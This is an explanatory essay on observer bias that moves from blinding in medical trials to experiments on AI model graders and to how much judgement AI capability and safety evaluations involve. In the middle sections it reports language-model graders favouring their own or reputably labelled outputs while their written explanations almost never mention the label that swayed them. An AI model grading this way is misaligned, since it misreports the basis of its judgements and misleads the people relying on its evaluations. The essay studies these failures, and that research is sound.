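Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most research on blinding compares different trials. The largest careful comparison is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Hróbjartsson, who had led the earlier reviews, was its senior author.

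The team started from 1,042 Cochrane reviews and kept meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. For each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded trials, then averaged the results across the meta-analyses. They considered the blinding of patients, carers and assessors separately instead of relying on the phrase "double-blind", and wrote to some trial teams to ask who had been blinded.

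For unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials. On average, trials with unblinded assessors did not report larger benefits. Exaggeration did not increase with subjectivity. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals around all three. The team found no average effect of blinding patients or carers.

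Moustgaard's team called this result surprising. The journal published the study with an editorial titled "Blindsided: challenging the dogma of masking in clinical trials". The team recommended that trials continue to blind assessors where possible, and asked other researchers to repeat the study.

*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reached a similar result for side effects. Among 858 drug trials, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07), and almost the same for subjective outcomes alone. The same researchers found differences between trials with blinded and unblinded patients, so their method could detect an effect of blinding.

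### Why the two methods disagree

MetaBLIND is open to confounding, because trials that blind their assessors also differ from other trials in ways that could affect the results. In 2013, Hróbjartsson and colleagues criticized earlier between-trial research for the same reason, noting that double-blind trials may be larger and better run.

This criticism is less damaging than it first appears. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had about three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. But if unblinded trials are worse in other ways too, those flaws should exaggerate their benefits, so the comparison should overstate the effect of unblinding rather than hide it. Adjusting for concealment, missing data, trial size or the blinding of patients, one at a time, left the ratio between 1.02 and 1.04.

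Confounding could still hide observer bias if unblinded trials had smaller real effects. Moustgaard's team gives the plausible example of trials that test a treatment under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients who may not follow it closely. Such trials may be less likely to use blinding, and their treatments may also work less well. If observer bias then inflated their results, their measured effects could match those of blinded trials.

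Misclassifying who was blinded would also pull the ratio towards 1. Assessors reported as blinded may have discovered which group patients were in, and blinding may have been used in some trials whose reports did not mention it. The researchers wrote to the teams behind 54 trials and heard back from 28. It remained unclear who was blinded in 6% of all the trials, but excluding these did not change the result for assessors.

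The choice of trials creates problems for both methods. MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. If everyone in a field blinds assessors because the risk of bias is obvious, that field contributes no data. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results already agree.

Trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors provide good evidence that observer bias happens, but they may overstate its size in an ordinary trial. Of the 21 such trials in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had clearly subjective outcomes. Researchers may also add a second assessor because they suspect that the first will be biased. In ten of the trials, they had used the blinded scores to check the unblinded ones, or kept the unblinded ones as a backup.

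In cancer research, comparing two assessments of the same patients has not always revealed a bias. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes earlier studies that compared assessments by hospitals' own investigators with those by central reviewers. Two found no apparent difference in how long patients went before their cancer grew or they died. For the share of patients whose tumours shrank, one study found that local investigators overestimated the response by 17.5%, while two others found no evidence of overestimation.

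Biases in opposite directions could also cancel in an average. If unblinded assessors produced a ratio of 0.80 in half of all trials and 1.25 in the other half, the average, taken on the logarithmic scale that researchers use, would be exactly 1, even though every trial would be wrong. The eye-infection trials show that this is possible. Such biases should make the results of unblinded trials more scattered than those of blinded ones. MetaBLIND looked for extra scatter, but the data were too sparse to show whether there was any.

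The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The 2012 interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's from 0.86 to 1.18, so both include an average ratio of 0.9, which would mean an exaggeration of about 10% rather than 36%.

### Later surveys and the 2025 update

Reviewers of this literature differ in how much weight they give to within-trial and between-trial comparisons. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared a between-trial ratio of 1.01 with the within-trial ratio of 0.64. The between-trial ratio combined subjective and objective outcomes, which could have diluted an effect on the subjective ones, but MetaBLIND later found the same ratio for subjective outcomes alone.

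Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding and judged nearly all of them to have a high or probably high risk of bias. Their pooled ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) in comparisons within trials and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) in comparisons between trials. The between-trial ratio points in the same direction as the within-trial reviews, but MetaBLIND and several smaller between-trial studies found little or no effect of blinding assessors. Only one study gave Pitre's team an estimate adjusted for other flaws, a ratio of 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), which the team rated as very uncertain.

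Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) were more confident. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, they surveyed 41 studies, estimated a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, and rated the certainty of that conclusion as high. They seem right that the bias exists but too confident about its usual size, given how few trials measure it directly and how those trials come to have two assessors.

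Moustgaard's team had asked for an update of the within-trial reviews, and she took part in one published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2025. It covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Besides trials with two assessments of each patient, it included trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded assessment. The main analysis used the 43 trials with sufficient data (7,055 patients) and gave a ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29% on average. Filling in estimates for the other 23 trials made no important difference.

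The exaggeration was larger in trials of non-drug treatments (0.62) and in trials with industry funding (0.57). As in 2012, the researchers found no significant link between how subjective an outcome was and how much the unblinded assessors exaggerated. However, the sample was poorly suited to testing the usual advice that blinding matters most for subjective outcomes, because 30 of the 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes and few had objective ones.

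## Experiments on graders who know which system they are grading, 2023 to 2026

The most direct medical evidence on observer bias came from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors scored the same patients. Researchers can repeat that design cheaply on AI graders by having a model grade the same work with and without a name attached. Only the name changes, so any consistent difference between the two grades is due to the name.

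### How a model grader works

A model grader is an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains a task, one or more responses to it, and instructions for judging them. Some graders give a score. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked models to rate a document's writing from 0 to 10 and return only the number. Other graders choose between two responses. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, told each model that it was an expert evaluator, showed it a question and two answers, and asked for the number of the better answer and a brief reason.

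Either kind of prompt can include a rubric, a list of criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), graders scored medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and then ranked them from best to worst. A model may give the same work different grades on different runs, so researchers often repeat each grading and average the results.

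A label in the prompt, such as the sentence "Response 1 was written by a human author" or just a file name, can reveal the source of a response to the grader. The text can also reveal the source, because each model has a characteristic vocabulary, layout and length, which remain after the name is deleted. A grader may recognise its own style or simply score familiar writing higher.

### Early work on self-preference

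Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, trace the research to Zheng and colleagues, who called the tendency self-enhancement bias in 2023. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. Wataoka and colleagues offered a different explanation the same year, finding that graders favour text with low perplexity, which the model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, so a grader could favour it without recognising it as its own.

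These early measurements could count a correct choice as bias, because strong models often do write the better answer. On difficult questions, a grader that cannot tell which answer is correct may also pick its own for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this and, by Chae's account, attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty. On one set of maths problems, the correction reduced a Qwen model's self-preference from 46.6 to 8.3 percentage points and made a small Llama model's slightly negative, but two other Qwen models still showed more than 18 points.

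### The same posts under different names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for the same ten titles. Each model then graded all 30 posts with no names, with the correct names, and with two sets of false names. The table shows the share of each grader's "best post" votes that went to its own posts. Random voting would give 33%.

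| Grader | No names | Correct names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |

Self-preference cannot explain the Gemini row, since Gemini voted against its own posts when they were labeled with its own name and for them when they were labeled with a rival's. The models seem to have responded to each name's reputation. Posts received more votes when labeled "Claude" and fewer when labeled "Gemini", whichever model had written them.

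The votes exaggerate how far the graders' assessments moved. When the same models rated coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the labels shifted the ratings by at most 12 points out of 100, but they shifted the votes by up to 50 points. Only one post can win each vote, so a small change in ratings can change the winner. Saraf's team also changed all three labels at once, so a post may have lost votes because a competitor got a better one.

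An evaluation is meant to find out which system is better, and a grader that lets reputation affect the score counts old evidence a second time and reports it as new. This is true even if Claude's posts usually are better, which would make the name evidence that a careful reader might use to settle a close call.

Popov found smaller average effects in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon graded four documents that Popov wrote without AI help, so no grader could be responding to its own style. Each document had six versions that differed only in the file name, such as "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey", and each model graded every version 152 times. An AI's name in the file name changed the average score, compared with a neutral name or "Sergey", by -0.09 points for the GPT model, -0.20 for Gemini and +0.12 for Claude.

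Effects on single documents were much larger than these averages. Claude scored an exam answer on economics 0.75 points higher when the file name credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini's average scores for "Chen" and "Sergey" differed little because a bonus of 0.24 for Chen on one document partly offset a penalty of 0.35 on another. Opposite biases could also have cancelled in the large comparisons of medical trials, but the data were too sparse to check. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) compared the scores of seven model graders on 58 questions with identities hidden and revealed, and also found that the shift in scores depended on the content.

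The effect of the file name also depended on how the grader received the file. When Popov put the exam answer and its file name directly into the prompt, the name "Claude" raised the average score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude ran inside a different software set-up with the same text, the averages were almost identical, at 5.57 and 5.58. When it opened an uploaded file, the name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This exploratory check used one document, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one testing system may not carry over to another.

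Some labels have no detectable effect. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review scientific papers with the authors hidden, with high-prestige authors and with low-prestige authors. In that order, one model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

### Explanations that do not mention the label

Many graders explain their choices, so a tester could try to detect a label effect by reading the explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues tested this with six models. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, labelled each item in a pair, and then swapped the labels. If a grader chose the first story in 60 of the 100 pairs when it carried the favoured label and in 44 after the swap, they recorded a shift of 16 percentage points. They also counted how often the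 explanations mentioned the label.

The table shows the results for stories, first with the labels "human" and "language model" and then with labels dating them to 2025 and 1950.

| Grader | Shift towards "human" | Explanations mentioning the source | Shift towards "2025" | Explanations mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
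| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

With 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be noise. If anything, the larger shifts understate how many choices changed, because a choice that moved towards "human" cancels out one that moved away from it. Yet the graders' explanations almost never mentioned the source.

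A grader's mention of a label is also an unreliable sign that the label influenced its choice. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. A tester who reads the explanations to check for label bias could therefore miss a large bias or suspect one that isn't there.

The team's average label effect was somewhat larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), and explanations mentioned the labels less often for stories (2% of cases) than for factual answers (10%). These six models are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current graders.

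### Grading work that has no style

Chae and colleagues wanted to know whether self-preference survives when a grader has no writing style to respond to. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. All 300 selections drew on the same prewritten sentences, so they differed in content but not in phrasing.

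A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So the selections contained some information that a grader could use to recognise the model, though probably much less than a page of prose would.

All ten models then graded every selection three times on a seven-point scale, without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae's team therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusted for each grader's severity and the quality of each model's selections. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten graders, and 0.003 after the team excluded two graders whose scores barely varied.

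Excluding graders can be as questionable as choosing an endpoint late, and here it turned a significant result into a null one. The team had a sound reason, because a grader that gives almost everything the same score reveals little about its preferences. The team also found no significant average effect in a second analysis that kept all ten graders and let self-preference differ between them. But the graders varied widely in that analysis, and some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down, so the result does not rule out self-preference in individual models.

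In the second experiment, the team paired 40 of each grader's own selections with 40 selections by other models to which the grader had given nearly the same scores when blinded. The grader then scored each selection three times labeled "your own selection" and three times labeled "another language model", so half the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
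|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points (P < .001), and the true source made almost no difference. All ten graders scored selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with their blinded scores, six graders raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "another". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered it for "another".

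The team repeated the label experiment on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Grading medical answers with and without names

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were presented in random order with their original style intact but the names hidden, and the models were told not to guess who had written what.

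To separate self-preference from quality, the team compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other graders did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest result, at 2.94 positions. The published win rates imply that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other graders ranked them about 4.7. All eight graders favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

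Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.97 is close to the maximum, because the other graders already placed its answers at about 2.0 and it could gain only about one position. Comparisons between graders on this measure can be misleading when one model's answers are much better than the rest.

For 200 of the questions, the same graders ranked the same answers again with the true names attached.

| Grader | Names hidden | Names shown | Change |
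|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.26 | 2.17 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.23 | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| All graders | 1.240 | 1.15 | −0.094 |

Showing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%. The confidence interval for the change (−0.148 to −0.040) excludes zero, but the change is much smaller than the self-preference already present when the names were hidden. The rubric did not cause that self-preference either. When the graders ranked the answers to 100 questions without a rubric, self-preference still averaged 1.26.

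This measure shows that each grader ranks its own answers higher than the other graders do, but it does not show who is right. A model could rank its own answer first because that answer correctly included something the other seven missed. Doctors' rankings of the same answers would help settle this, but Ansari's team had not finished collecting them. Still, it would be surprising if all eight models were right to favour themselves, including the two Qwen models whose answers the panel ranked last.

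### What remains after the name is hidden

In Chae's study, self-preference vanished under blinding, and labels changed the scores. In Ansari's, self-preference was large under blinding, and names hardly affected the scores. The most likely reason is that Chae's selections contained no original wording, so the label was the grader's only clear clue to who had made them. Ansari's answers were full of each model's own phrasing, formatting and reasoning, so a name gave the grader little extra information.

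The labels also differed in ways that may have contributed. Chae's labels explicitly marked the grader's own work, whereas a grader that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognize that the name refers to itself. Ansari used only true names, so they never contradicted the text. False names might have changed the rankings more, as they did in Saraf's experiment.

Popov's second experiment, which measured the effects of style and file name on the same scale, supports the style explanation. The three models wrote 90 texts and graded them under eight file names. With a neutral name, the GPT model scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted from its general severity and the texts' general quality, and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher. Putting the correct family name on those texts instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini. Claude scored its own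 texts 0.28 points lower than predicted, so not all current models favor their own writing.

Hiding the name therefore removes the effect of the label but not the effect of the text itself, so the grade still depends on who wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues call the remaining effect affinity rather than recognition, since a grader may favour familiar writing without identifying its source.

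Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce graders' preference for their own answers by disguising the writing. Replacing some words with synonyms made graders worse at recognising their own answers and reduced this preference. They then had the grader paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both would be in the grader's style. They expected this to remove the remaining clues, but recognition and self-preference both increased. Their explanation is that once the styles match, the grader favours the answer whose content it agrees with, which is usually its own.

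Agreement of this kind is harder to deal with than style. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose may write that dose in its answer and then mark the answer correct. Disguising the answer cannot prevent this, because the error is in the content the grader has to read.

Telling a grader which system it is can affect its preferences, as can labelling the work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports an association test in which a version of ChatGPT, told that it was ChatGPT, favoured the name ChatGPT over Gemini with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is neutral. When the same model was told that it was Gemini, the score fell to 0.002.

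### Labels about the part AI played

A label can also describe how much of the work AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. The researchers replaced only that statement and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers, which rated the papers from 0 to 10.

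None of the six reviewers gave a significantly lower rating when the statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research. Three did when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. Of these three, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its rating the most, by 0.48 points when the team asked for a rating alone. All six lowered their ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done everything.

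A half-point difference in rating can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Leysen's team simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on a single AI reviewer's ratings. Reviewing a paper again sometimes changes the decision, so they subtracted the rate at which that happened. With Argon as the reviewer, the agent statement raised the rejection rate by a further 16 percentage points among papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

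This penalty is less clearly a bias. Someone who cannot rerun an experiment might reasonably trust it less after learning that an AI agent ran it. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking anything, and that doubt should lead reviewers to examine the evidence more closely. That seems right for a reviewer with access to the code and data, but these reviewers had only the paper.

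### People as graders

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran the same label experiment on 556 people and 13 models. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The graders chose which version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often graders chose GPT-4's version.

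| Graders | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Human and model graders both favoured whichever version carried the human label, and the models did so more strongly. The last column overstates the bias in an ordinary unblinded evaluation because it adds the effect of a false label to that of a true one. Correct labels alone lowered GPT-4's score by about 7.5 points with human graders and 19.6 with model graders.

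One label in this experiment named Queneau, a celebrated French writer, and the other named a piece of software. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a bias of similar size. They did not repeat it on people, so the 13.7-point bias among people may partly reflect Queneau's fame.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, also found a preference of more than 30% for text labelled "Human Generated", although raters could not tell human from AI text when blinded. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites similar results for other kinds of work, including an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made.

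People can also overlook faults in writing they believe is human. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 3.35 when participants believed a person had written them, 2.53 when they believed AI had, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. The AI label did not lower ratings in this experiment, but the human label raised them for comments with a fallacy.

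Nahar's team gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. This conflicts with Haverals and Martin, who found models more biased than people. The tasks may explain the conflict, because identifying a fallacy has a right answer, while judging how well a text matches a literary style is partly a matter of taste. Haverals and Martin also forced a choice between two versions, so a slight preference can change the verdict.

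Not every experiment on people finds an effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers' average ratings of short stories did not differ significantly between those with a human label (4.72), an AI label (4.52) and no label (4.37). With roughly 250 readers in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Leysen and colleagues also cite a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated paper abstracts, including those by AI, higher when told who or what had written them.

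None of these experiments on people compared one AI company's name with another's, though a tester choosing between two products would see both names. Saraf's results suggest that brand names can strongly affect model graders, but these experiments did not test whether people respond the same way.

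## What graders know in current capability and safety evaluations

An assessor who knows which system produced a piece of work can bias the result only if scoring it requires judgement. AI evaluations differ widely in how much judgement they require, as did prayer trials, some of which counted deaths while others graded hospital stays.

### From checked answers to judged ones

A computer can check some outcomes without human help. A formal proof is written in a language that a program can check, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. The very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, also have answers that a program can check.

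Other tests have a definite outcome. The UK government's AI Security Institute has models attack simulated company networks, and a model either takes control of the network or does not. The testers' choices can make the test easier or harder, but an assessor who likes the model cannot easily record a failed attack as a success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, sorted earlier tests of AI research ability by how researchers had scored them. Most used a program, as in MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions with fixed scoring rules. But the automatically scored group also includes MLR-Bench, in which language models grade research on 201 topics against a rubric. That scoring involves no humans but is still subjective, because it depends on a model's judgment. Kirgis's team also notes that Anthropic, the developer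 of Claude, has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of AI improving itself. A language model also judged those sessions.

| What decides the outcome | Example | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A program | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| A definite end state | Control of a simulated network | The defences, the model's starting access and the time allowed |
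| An instrument | The share of living cells in a sample | The threshold for success |
| A person or model grader | The quality of a research paper | The standard, and the verdict in each case |

### A laboratory trial with hidden groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused to make a virus. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

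The participants knew which group they were in, but the investigators, the statistician, the analysts and all but two of the staff did not. Each participant had a secret code for labelling samples, such as WZQZ, and a nickname for everything else, such as Wise Wolf. Two couriers who knew the groups collected the samples but did not assess them. The team mixed samples from both groups into batches so nobody could guess a sample's group from when it arrived. The individual codes also avoided the weakness of the odd and even record numbers in Harris's prayer trial.

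The trial was carefully blinded, though its outcomes hardly needed it because instruments did most of the measuring. After the laboratory work had ended, the researchers lowered one threshold, for the amount of virus produced, to a fifth of its original value. They made this change before unblinding, so they could not tell which group it would help.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%, P = .059). Hong's team also estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), but they designed this analysis after the results were known, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

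### Freelance projects beside a human reference

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents could complete paid freelance work. Its 240 projects came from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and each included a brief and a professional's finished work. Trained workers and subject experts compared an AI agent's version with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict of three graders determined the result. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

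The graders saw the professional's work as the "reference" and the agent's as the "alternative", and they were trained to spot common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical text in images, so they very likely knew which version came from AI. Knowing this could have made them harsher, but they were also trained not to penalise an agent for small flaws that the professional's work shared. In a separate comparison, graders chose between the work of two AI agents, which the researchers paired in random order. Mazeika and colleagues do not mention blinding for either procedure.

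The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on whether the AI work was acceptable. Almost every project failed, so they would have agreed often even by chance. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). When graders compared two AI agents, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. This is better evidence that they were responding to something in the work, though a shared bias would also produce agreement.

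Mazeika's team rechecked every project that graders had passed, but checked only a random sample of 50 comparisons for work that graders had wrongly failed. They found none, though the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score. STEP's blinded auditor, by contrast, checked every patient's record. Rechecking only the successes can lower a score but never raise it. The team had good reason to concentrate on successes, because one false success matters a great deal when an agent has only six.

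Observer bias would be a poor explanation for a very large difference between two agents. If one passed 20% of the projects and another passed 40%, the gap would be 48 projects. Reclassifying 3% of the projects, the median correction in the 2012 review of medical trials, would change only about seven verdicts.

Knowing the source could matter more in close comparisons between current models. Many of the 2025 failures were obvious, such as a corrupted file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, and graders would have rejected these whatever they hoped. As the work improves, more cases become hard to judge. Mazeika's team expected graders to agree less as the AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and longer evaluations. Adding a second professional's version of each project, under the same "alternative" label, would also show how often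 graders reject competent human work.

### Authors who graded an answer to their own question

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agent wrote a paper on each question, and researchers from the original study reviewed it as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

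The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach, having spent months developing their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues name both problems and list non-blind reviewing as a limitation. Two of the reviewers were also among twelve collaborators who had predicted the outcome, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak accept or better. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

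One paper needed two more points to reach the upper half of the scale, and the other needed three. Leysen's harshest AI reviewer showed that a penalty that large for AI authorship is possible, but here other evidence supports the rejections. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them regardless of their reviews. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form also never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults. Its verdicts are weaker support than they seem, because two bad papers can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

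The obvious alternative is to submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, as the company Sakana did with three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system. One scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. Kirgis's team objects that conference reviewers often lack time or expertise, and that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Blinding does not fix this, nor does it stop a developer from submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances.

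The team gave up blinding to get reviewers who knew the subject thoroughly. This seems reasonable for papers this weak, but it would be much harder to defend for a borderline paper, where a small preference could decide the verdict.

### A developer's verdict on its own models

Developers usually release a new model with a system card that describes how they tested it. Some now also publish broader risk reports. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

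Anthropic gives four grounds for this conclusion: its experience with earlier models and with training designed to be adversarial, the particular training the current models received, and its own alignment assessment. It treats each ground as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" overall. Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if their errors are independent, but if the same people weigh all four with the same hopes, their bias could affect each one.

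A company assessing its own models knows whose they are, but its graders can still work blind, for instance by scoring unlabelled transcripts from several companies' models. Readers of any alignment assessment need to know whether the graders worked blind, because much of the evidence about a model's intentions is open to interpretation.

Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment risk assessment, which concerns Claude's own model family. Claude is therefore not an independent reviewer, though the direction of any bias is hard to predict because some models favour their own work and others mark it down.

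### Which way an assessor might lean

In medicine, unblinded assessors usually favoured the new treatment, but in the eye-infection trials they favoured the established one. Assessors of AI could also be biased in different directions, depending on what they want or expect.

A developer's staff may hope their model is judged safe, because a bad verdict can delay a product, but the effect of this hope on their verdicts is still conjecture. VentureBeat described an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than a Claude model, a result Anthropic had no reason to want. That result doesn't show that either company's staff would judge their own model and a rival's in the same way. To find out, both companies would have to run the same tests on both models and compare the gaps they found between the models' scores. They would also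 have to agree on the tests in advance because, according to Anthropic, "designing these scenarios involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

A critic who has spent years worrying about AI may read an unclear transcript as a sign of danger, though this too is conjecture. Kirgis's study provides a small related check, although it concerned scepticism about AI's abilities rather than its safety. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the team reported that the agents completed all the engineering. That outcome required little judgement. Assessing the quality of the papers required much more, and that result matched what most collaborators had thought likely. Observer bias would produce this pattern, but so would agents that are good at engineering and bad at research.

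Professionals may mark down machine work out of pride or fear for their jobs, though the evidence is indirect and mixed. Members of the public preferred work labeled as human in several experiments, but the machine-learning experts in Akpinar's study did not mark abstracts down for being by AI. Kirgis's reviewers, who were judging work in their own specialty, praised the agents' literature reviews and their handling of real experiments, which they would have had little reason to do if they were determined to fail a machine.

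### Outside and embedded assessors

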